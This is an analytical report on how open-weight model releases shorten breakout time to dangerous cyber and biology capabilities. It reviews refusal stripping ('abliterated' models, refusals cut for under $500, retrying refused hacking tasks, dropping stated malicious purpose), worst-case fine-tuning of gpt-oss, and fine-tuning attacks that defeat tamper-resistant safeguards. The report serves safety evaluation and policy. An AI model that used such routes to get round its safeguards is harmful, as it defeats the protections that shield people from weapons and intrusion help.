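# Latent capability in open-weight AI releases and the credibility of promises not to acquire dangerous capabilities

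## What is latent capability, and why does publishing model weights add to it?

A latent capability is one that an actor lacks today but could develop with the means available to it. The actor may be a state, a company, a criminal group or an individual. The idea comes from the study of nuclear weapons. A country with an enrichment plant, a stock of uranium and good engineers may have no bomb but be close to building one. In artificial intelligence (AI), the means are computing power, data, skill and the published parts of other people's models, and the capabilities that cause concern include breaking into computer networks and helping to make biological weapons. Several developers now publish very strong models for anyone to download, which brings many actors closer to such capabilities at once and may also weaken promises not to acquire them.

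### What a developer publishes

A large AI model is essentially a list of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, a program runs the model over huge amounts of data and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Training a large model from scratch takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. This computing power is known as compute. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It takes far less compute because the model already has its general abilities. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it picks up some of the stronger model's skill without anyone copying the weights.

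Most of the best models are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send in requests. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Such a release provides less than "open source" usually implies. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the recipe for the training data. The omission matters little for latent capability because fine-tuning a model doesn't require its original data. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), access to the weights lets someone repurpose a model.

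A test on release day measures what the model does as shipped, with the prompts and tools the tester happened to use. The same weights may be capable of more with better prompting, added software tools or further training. Drawing out this extra capability is called elicitation. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a set of tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, and the testers got round this by trying the same task again a few times. The model already had the skill in that case, but in others it lacks the skill and someone would have to train it in, which costs more and may fail. Both count as latent capability, though they differ in how much time and money an actor would need to obtain the capability. To measure that, a tester has to do what a determined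 misuser would do and train the model further, looking for the most dangerous performance its weights allow. Researchers have run several of these worst-case fine-tuning tests.

### Breakout time

In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2010) asks how quickly a government could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to, starting from its current expertise and technology. Much of this subject rests on that question. He distinguishes it from the question of self-sufficiency, which is whether a country could eventually develop a weapon without outside help.

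Scholars who merged the two got strange results. One dataset scored countries on things like nitric acid production and car manufacture, and did not treat enriched uranium or plutonium as indispensable. For 2001 it placed Trinidad and Tobago closer to the bomb than North Korea, which tested one five years later. Sagan's complaint was that the researchers had counted what was easy to count and passed over the scarce ingredient. The nearest thing to fissile material in AI is arguably a strong trained model, since that is the part most actors could not make for themselves, and an open-weight release hands over exactly that. (The analogy has limits. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs a laboratory, however good the model.)

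How quickly a country could build a nuclear weapon depends on what it already has. In 1977 a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter estimated that nine countries with access to fissile material, among them Japan, Canada and Sweden, could each have a weapon within one year. Fifteen that had a reactor but no separated material would need four years, and all others at least six. Urgency can also shorten the time. Sagan cites a 2006 study by Robert Harney and colleagues in which a uranium programme took about 338 weeks at a normal pace and 260 as a crash effort. Sagan thought both sets of figures relied too heavily on American experience, and he doubted that any general measure of latency could work, because two states at the same technical threshold may take very different times to build a weapon.

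The same discipline carries over to AI. Breakout time is the shortest time in which a named actor could go from where it stands to a specified dangerous capability. Leave out the actor, the capability or the starting point and the phrase has no definite value: "the breakout time of an open model" is about as meaningful as the travel time of a road. Once all of them are fixed, breakout time equals the time of the fastest route open to that actor:

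breakout time = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Each T is the time one route would take. The actor might fine-tune published weights, distil a rival's model, train its own, steal one, or wait for someone to publish a better model.

A release therefore shortens an actor's breakout time only if it opens a faster route than the best one the actor already had. Suppose a small group with a little money for rented chips would need three years to train a suitable model, if it could do so at all, but one month to fine-tune a newly published one. The release cuts its breakout time from three years to one month. A leading laboratory that could get the same capability out of an unreleased model in two weeks gains nothing from the release. The small group also gains little if an equally good open model came out last month. That older model is a substitute, meaning another route to an equivalent capability. The risk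 that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow is its marginal risk.

People care about breakout time mostly because it limits how long others have to respond. Suppose breakout takes six months and the response, such as sanctions or a mass repair of vulnerable software, takes two months to carry out. Others then have four months to notice the attempt and decide what to do. This remainder is the response window, and it is negative if the response takes longer than the breakout.

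### Published weights and private computing power

Latent capability comes mainly from published weights and from large-scale computing power. Anyone can get published weights, but only a few companies and states have computing power on that scale and the researchers who know how to use it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. A company or state with a large share of this computing power may be close to a dangerous capability that nobody has published, and even a complete halt to open-weight releases would not change that.

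Most people who download Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, cannot run it, though, as Tom's Hardware noted in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Its weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it lists 64 or more AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below.

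This barrier is real but probably won't last. People can rent chips, and AISI estimated that one long simulated network attack with V4-Pro costs $1.19 at DeepSeek's list prices. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of the best models within a year or less. Fine-tuning a model usually takes more memory than running it, so fewer people can modify the largest models than can run them.

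### What a release changes

A company that runs a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban accounts, fix failed safeguards, or withdraw the model. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found and banned users whose work could have supported biological weapons development. It could do this because every request passes through its own systems, as CBS News explained in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). A developer permanently loses these options after an open-weight release, because anyone can copy the weights, share them, and run them on private machines that the developer can't monitor.

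Licences do not reliably control how people use published weights. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence forbade it. Safeguards built into the weights stay with every copy, but they help only to the extent that they survive further training, a property known as tamper resistance. Many fail after very little further training. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under the search term "abliterated", which means altered to stop refusing requests. That figure excludes altered models that were kept private, which nobody can count.

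A release therefore permanently shortens other actors' breakout times. Anyone can start from the published weights, which remain available as fine-tuning methods improve and chips get cheaper. A developer can test a model before release only against the methods that exist at the time. It can later become easier to get from the same weights to a dangerous capability, and the developer can't reverse that.

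The openness that rules out recall also has benefits. Users can keep their data in-house and rely on a model that no supplier will change. Defenders benefit too. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by AI agents belonging to OpenAI, because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified its analysis as an attack. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. A release can therefore shorten a breakout and speed up the response to it, and the net effect on the response window depends on which effect is larger.

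### Promises not to acquire

A non-acquisition commitment is a promise by a state or company not to build or obtain a specified capability. It differs from a promise not to use a capability, which a state can make while holding a full arsenal. Wohlstetter's team identified the weakness of non-acquisition commitments in 1977, when they warned of countries "nearing the bomb without breaking promises not to make it". Similarly, a company that has promised not to acquire AI models able to attack networks on their own can keep that promise while it buys chips, hires security researchers and trains ever better programming models.

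Latent capability raises three questions that people tend to confuse: whether it is a risk in itself, how it affects trust between parties who exchange promises, and how to account for it when assessing a release. Answering one doesn't necessarily settle the others. Someone may think that a latent capability harms nobody until an actor tries to acquire it, and still think that it makes a treaty hard to trust. A release may also add to latent capability and still be worth making, because the benefits are large or because a substitute is already available.

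### Where open-weight models stand

How much a release puts within reach depends partly on how good open models are. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes each leading open model's score on a common index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, since the lag grows by a day each day until the next release. Epoch AI, which averages over such swings, reported a lag of four months for January to May 2026. The lag is not clearly shrinking, since Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large open model of 2024, was only 71 days behind at launch.

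The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) found in October that the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months using an earlier GLM model, and warned that open models might not match the jump that two closed models had made in April.

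One of those two was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company described as the first model able to build sophisticated, complete attacks on software by itself. Anthropic released it only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but an experiment by Epoch AI supports their judgment. In it, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

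A newer comparison found an even smaller gap. The testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026). The gap was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, where the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27.

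All these figures contain errors, some of which understate the lag while others overstate it. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they can see. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Both points suggest that open models are further behind than the headline numbers indicate. But the testers mostly evaluated the open models as released, and AISI says that it did not pursue special elicitation and probably underestimated them slightly. The lag is a fair first guess at how long an actor who only downloads open models will wait for a new closed-model capability, but an actor willing to train the weights further may get it sooner.

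## How much more can a published model be made to do than it does on release day?

Three gaps determine how far an actor who holds a model's weights can push it beyond its release-day scores. The model may refuse to give help that it is able to give. It may lack a skill that further training would add. And people may later find methods that get more out of the same weights. Removing refusals can take a day or two of work, adding skill may cost a million dollars or more, and an actor only has to wait for better methods.

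### Refusals

A published model's refusals are easy to remove. Researchers from Constellation, Brown University, Imperial College London and elsewhere evaluated Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. According to the summary *Automated draft from LLL*, one tester cut its refusals from 100% to 5% with about ten hours of work and less than $500 of compute, and the model kept its core capabilities.

What an actor gains by this depends on what the model knows. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the gain for two families of open models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, at sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. They measured accuracy with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which are harmless in themselves but stand in for dangerous knowledge. They measured compliance by counting how often a model answered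 openly dangerous requests. Then they multiplied the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the difference in this score between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

In biology, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the stripped versions complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, so Meta's safety training had evidently taught the models to refuse without removing their knowledge. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. Multiplying accuracy by 95% compliance gives a score of roughly 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest, while nearly all the originals scored below 0.05. The safety gap therefore widens with scale, but someone who tested only the original models would see almost no trend.

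The direction of this result is easier to trust than its size. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as well as it answers harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues accept that this may overstate the danger. Random guessing would also score 25% on a four-option test, so 55% is less impressive than it looks. One of the two stripping methods they tried lowered scores on harmless questions by 10 to 30 points, although the drop was smaller in larger models and the other method caused almost no loss.

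Some newer models hardly need their safeguards stripped. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around refusals. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on a piece of software. It also refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

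These findings are compatible if GLM-5.2's refusals depend mostly on how a request is worded. A hacker who leaves out the malicious purpose gets help. For hacking, the gap between what the model would do and what it could do was already close to zero on release day, so removing its refusals would add little. The picture is less clear for biology, where GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions far more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

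### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals adds no skill, but further training might. OpenAI tested how much it could add by attacking its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who could not train a comparable model from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

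They chose biology and cybersecurity, and left out the third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level there. In both domains they used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One round of training rewarded the model for answering instead of refusing, which cut refusals to nearly zero while preserving general ability. They then trained the biology version with a web browser and specialist data, and the cyber version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text.

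The main comparison was with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, which the company had already rated below its "High" level. A model reaches High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues also tested three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, without training them further. The table combines their results with the expert scores and some comparisons from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

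| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss after the extra training | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | about 20% | rose from 0% to above the experts | lower |
| Obscure laboratory know-how, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | between the two | one point higher |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | below the experts | lower |
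| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | below the experts | lower |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | none | rose slightly, within the margin of error | three points lower |
| Attacks on small simulated networks, without hints | none | 0% before and after | the same, 0% |

The model's biology results clearly improved. The most striking change, from 0% to above the experts, started at zero only because the released model refused to answer those questions. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and adding web browsing, and some to greater skill in biology. The model was furthest from expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it stayed below the experts even after training aimed at that weakness.

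Cybersecurity performance barely improved, and the same two factors help to explain why. The released model already attempted every hacking task, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing gave it useful information in only 4% of cases. Its failures were mostly general ones, such as wasting time on slow operations, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily on this kind of work, and further training on a few hundred hacking puzzles did not fix the remaining weaknesses.

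The one-point lead over o3 in laboratory know-how is weak evidence of a real advantage. OpenAI's model card ranks o3 first on that test, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of the model, while the card covers the released one, which may explain the discrepancy. The margin of error on some of the tests is also several points.

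SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High in either domain. Wallace and colleagues judged that publishing it might add a little to what open models could already do in biology, and this finding contributed to the decision to release.

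### What a bigger effort might reach

The study reports the result of roughly one level of effort. Wallace and colleagues chart how one biology score climbed during training, but they plot it against training steps rather than spending. Readers therefore can't tell what a group with a tenth of the budget would have reached, or a state with a hundred times as much. A curve of capability against spending would be more useful for estimating breakout time than any single score.

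Several choices probably kept the scores down. The training data was fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The software around the model was basic, and other researchers have improved results by letting one AI agent delegate work to others. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the original training data, and the testers did not put it back. That could matter, because the testers think many harmful capabilities depend more on pulling together knowledge than on reasoning. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations made by outside reviewers. One it declined was to rerun every test with stronger software around the model, because it expected little gain.

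Some evidence supports that expectation. In cybersecurity, the team also tried training on worked solutions and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but no method added more than four points. Repeated attempts looked more promising, and they estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker hunting for flaws in a private copy of a program can tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network usually can't.

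It also matters which attacker a test assumes. Zhang argues that evaluators, like anyone estimating a breakout time, should specify this attacker in advance, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI did state its assumptions, but they involve two different kinds of people. The High level in biology concerns help to novices, while the attacker who does the training is rich and skilled, and Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice would have. However, a skilled group could retrain a model and publish it, and a novice would then only have to run it.

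Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with other open models is biased. They retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals, so they underestimated the worst that the rivals could be made to do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to existing models than it probably was. The test therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate of marginal risk, but a less cautious one of the most that anyone could get out of gpt-oss.

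### Stronger models since then

In August 2025 no model in OpenAI's tests, open or closed, could complete an attack on any of the five small simulated networks without hints. By July 2026 an open model, Kimi K3, could sometimes complete a much longer attack. AISI and CAISI tested it on a simulated corporate network where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

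A persistent attacker could do better than the average. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), although a rate estimated from one success is unreliable. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, with no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path deliberately included for the attacker to find.

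K3 did worse at building attacks from known software flaws. ExploitBench tests this with 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never took full control of the target program, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

CAISI's earlier assessment found a similar gap. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. On a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, it scored 39.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reported in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model did best on short, self-contained technical tasks. Similarly, AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the simulated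 attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

An actor needs specialist data to overcome a model's lack of hacking skill, but ordinary progress in AI agents may fix weak persistence and planning without anyone setting out to build a weapon. The gpt-oss failures suggest that the obstacle is planning, at least for models of that generation.

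Targeted training by a developer may have achieved more than OpenAI's test did. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for cyber work, and the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. This does not refute the gpt-oss result, because Z.ai had a stronger model to begin with and the resources of a full developer, and the effect of the cyber training is hard to separate from everything else that changed between versions. But it suggests that the flat result of 2025 reflects the limits of gpt-oss more than the limits of cyber training in general.

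CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place and described the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. AISI and CAISI published the K3 results on 23 July, and Forkast reported that Moonshot released the weights four days later. These results don't show what either model could do after a million dollars of further training.

### Methods that arrive after release

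Mathematics provides a harmless example of what a method discovered after a model's release can do. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already published, on 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours. When the model was about to stop thinking while it was answering, they could also add the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work.

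On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the model went from 8 correct answers to 17. Its score rose from 84% to 93% on another set of competition problems, and from 49% to 59.6% on doctoral-level science questions. The weights were the same ones people had already downloaded, but a test on the day Alibaba released the model would not have shown these gains because the method did not exist yet.

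The s1 paper reported a smooth rise in performance as the model thought for longer, but Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of that rise to cutting the model's thinking short at the low end, not to extending it at the high end. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the main gain, which came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone took the model from 8 problems to 15, and the extra thinking added only two more.

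Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIMO* that a model gains its mathematical knowledge during its original training, and that a few good examples then show it how to use that knowledge rather than teaching it new mathematics. Trained on only 817 examples, their model scored 57.1% on the same kind of competition and 94.8% on the broader problem set. Earlier models trained on about a hundred times as much data had scored 6.5% and 59.2%.

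Two details of the s1 work fit this explanation. Training on all 59,000 examples the team collected was not much better than training on the best 1,000. And by the team's own grading, only about 54% of the answers in the smaller set were correct, so the model was probably learning a way of working more than a body of facts. But more data did help DeepSeek, which trained a model of the same size on some 800,000 examples and got 72.6% on the competition, against s1's 56.7%. The small set also took more to build than its size suggests. Its worked reasoning came from a stronger Google model, and 1,000 examples picked at random did far worse than the chosen ones.

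These gains do not necessarily carry over to dangerous skills. If Ye and colleagues are right, a few examples work only where the model already has the knowledge. Models see enormous amounts of mathematics in training, but a developer can try to keep hazardous biology out. A model may also already have a particular gain when it is released. Gpt-oss could already reason at length when OpenAI released it, which may be why training it on worked hacking solutions brought no improvement. Any further gain would have to come from a method that nobody has thought of yet, and its size is hard to guess.

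Older evidence suggests that such improvements are common. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques applied after a model's main training, such as better prompts, added tools and fine-tuning. They estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates came from published results rather than new experiments, and a technique that helped with one task often did little for another. Prompts can still bring small gains. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a particular prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

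It follows that a test on release day gives a lower bound. Let C(t) be the best performance that anyone with a given budget can get from a fixed set of weights, using the methods known at time t. People rarely forget methods, so C doesn't fall. A tester tries only some of the methods available, which means that, apart from errors in the test itself:

measured score ≤ C(release day) ≤ C(any later day)

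A low score on release day is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it gets weaker as methods improve. A high score is stronger evidence of capability, since later methods cannot take the capability away. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. But the bound applies only to performance on the test. A model that does well on written questions about laboratory work may still be of little use to someone doing that work.

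Later methods also tend to improve every open model at once, so a release that added little when it came out may continue to add little compared with other open models, even as all of them become more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues similarly warn that open models could reach the High level through a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last.

### Hardware and skill

The largest models are hard to modify. Dombrowski and colleagues' tools can strip safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a single machine with eight high-end chips. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, they had to write separate software and use a compressed copy, and they could apply only one of their two methods. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is larger still.

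*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that for the largest open models, the risk of malicious modification comes mainly from well-resourced actors. (Z.ai co-wrote the framework and publishes such models, so it has an interest in the answer.) The conclusion is plausible for adding new skills. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker had a budget in the millions and a team that knew how to run reinforcement learning, and few criminal groups have either. The conclusion is much less convincing for removing refusals, because one tester removed most of Kimi K2.5's for under $500.

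Tse and colleagues also point out that one altered copy can reach many users. The difficulty of modifying a very large model therefore protects people only as long as everyone who succeeds keeps the result private. Once somebody publishes an altered version, others only need to be able to run it.

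## Can developers keep a dangerous capability out of reach of fine-tuning?

Developers can make a dangerous capability harder to reach by fine-tuning, but nobody has yet shown that they can put it out of reach. Anyone who has the weights can keep training them until their money or data runs out. It therefore makes sense to treat a safeguard as an attempt to lengthen breakout time, and to judge it by how much more time, data and money an attacker would need.

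A safeguard can lengthen the breakout time only up to the time the actor's next-fastest route would take. Suppose an actor could fine-tune a model to a given capability in one month, while its next-fastest route, perhaps waiting for a rival's unprotected model, would take three. A safeguard that delays the fine-tuning by d months changes the breakout time from 1 month to min(1 + d, 3) months, so a delay of twenty months adds no more than a delay of two.

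### Suppressing what a model already knows

Developers add most safeguards after the main training. One is refusal training, which an attacker can undo in hours. Another, unlearning, goes further by training the model to do badly on a chosen subject, for example by scrambling its internal activity whenever the subject comes up. The model then fails tests on that subject, but a little fine-tuning usually restores the knowledge, which suggests that most of it stayed in the weights.

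Tamper-resistant training tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, the best-known version. The method repeatedly simulates a short attack of 64 fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. It checks how the attacked copy handles hazardous text, then changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The training objective also penalises damage to ordinary abilities.

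They tried this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways, each for 500 steps by default. The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No safeguard | Standard unlearning, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General accuracy lost to TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
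| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

The attacks recovered most of what standard unlearning had hidden and little of what TAR had hidden. The price was a noticeably worse model.

Later tests were less favourable. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), Qi and colleagues overturned the original conclusions about TAR and one other defence by re-running the attacks with small changes, such as a different random seed or different data. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, some with added defences. It searched for the best settings for each attack and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its general score. The worst attack raised every model's score for harmful,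 usable answers above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The TAR model scored 0.12 lower than its unprotected original, but before any attack it got only about 18% on a general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format. Attackers and ordinary users alike would have little reason to choose such a model.

The same researchers showed how a narrow test can mislead. They tuned a defence called Booster on a Qwen model and then attacked it with at most 64 steps of training, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 in this test, but against a full-strength attack the score was at least 0.82. Both measurements are correct, but a developer who published only the first would badly overstate the delay. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found that papers on new defences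 often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred.

Zloczower and colleagues trained for longer. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each at three speeds, passing three times through 9,000 harmful examples. All 72 runs made the model more harmful. Even a tiny rise would count, but the average rise was 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On one Llama model at the fastest speed, the defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some runs produced a harmful model only by making it less capable.

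Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to the attacker moving second. The developer has to train a defence before release, against attacks of some assumed size, and the attacker then decides how long to train. This explanation is convincing and applies to any defence of this kind. But the newer tests mostly measured whether a model would answer harmful requests, so they are weaker evidence about TAR, which tries to suppress knowledge.

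### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead remove hazardous text from the training data, so that the model never learns the material. An attacker then has to find the missing information and teach it to the model, which takes more training and, above all, more data than recovering suppressed knowledge. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, and a few examples may be enough to make it accessible again.

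O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist biology vocabulary, and a small classifier could then clear the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a final phase. Filtering with the classifier as well took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

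The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions when they couldn't compare the answer options. Hiding the options matters because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no loss. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of specialist biology text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly broke those defences, even though it taught no biology, but it didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of biology.

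In absolute terms this is still a small obstacle. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one such attack at about $50 in rented chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the obstacle is small, since anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect data to be the main bottleneck. The biology text they used belongs to a set of test materials that cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how good the data would have to be, though. The same filter might delay a group without data by many months, but a laboratory that already has the data by only an afternoon.

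The experiment was also modest in scale. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on a standard biology benchmark, so the models were weak even for their size. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor measure of how much practical help a model could give with a weapon.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt, which requires no fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool could fetch such text itself, and Wallace and colleagues attributed part of gpt-oss's gains in biology to web browsing. Adding a defence that scrambles the model's processing of hazardous topics stopped the filtered models from using the supplied abstracts, but no combination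 of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is persuasive for one fact in one abstract, but less so for a long project, where much of a model's value is in finding and combining hundreds of documents that a novice could not follow.

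### Newer ways to filter

Removing whole documents from the training data discards harmless text and misses hazardous passages in documents that seem harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual words and phrases instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

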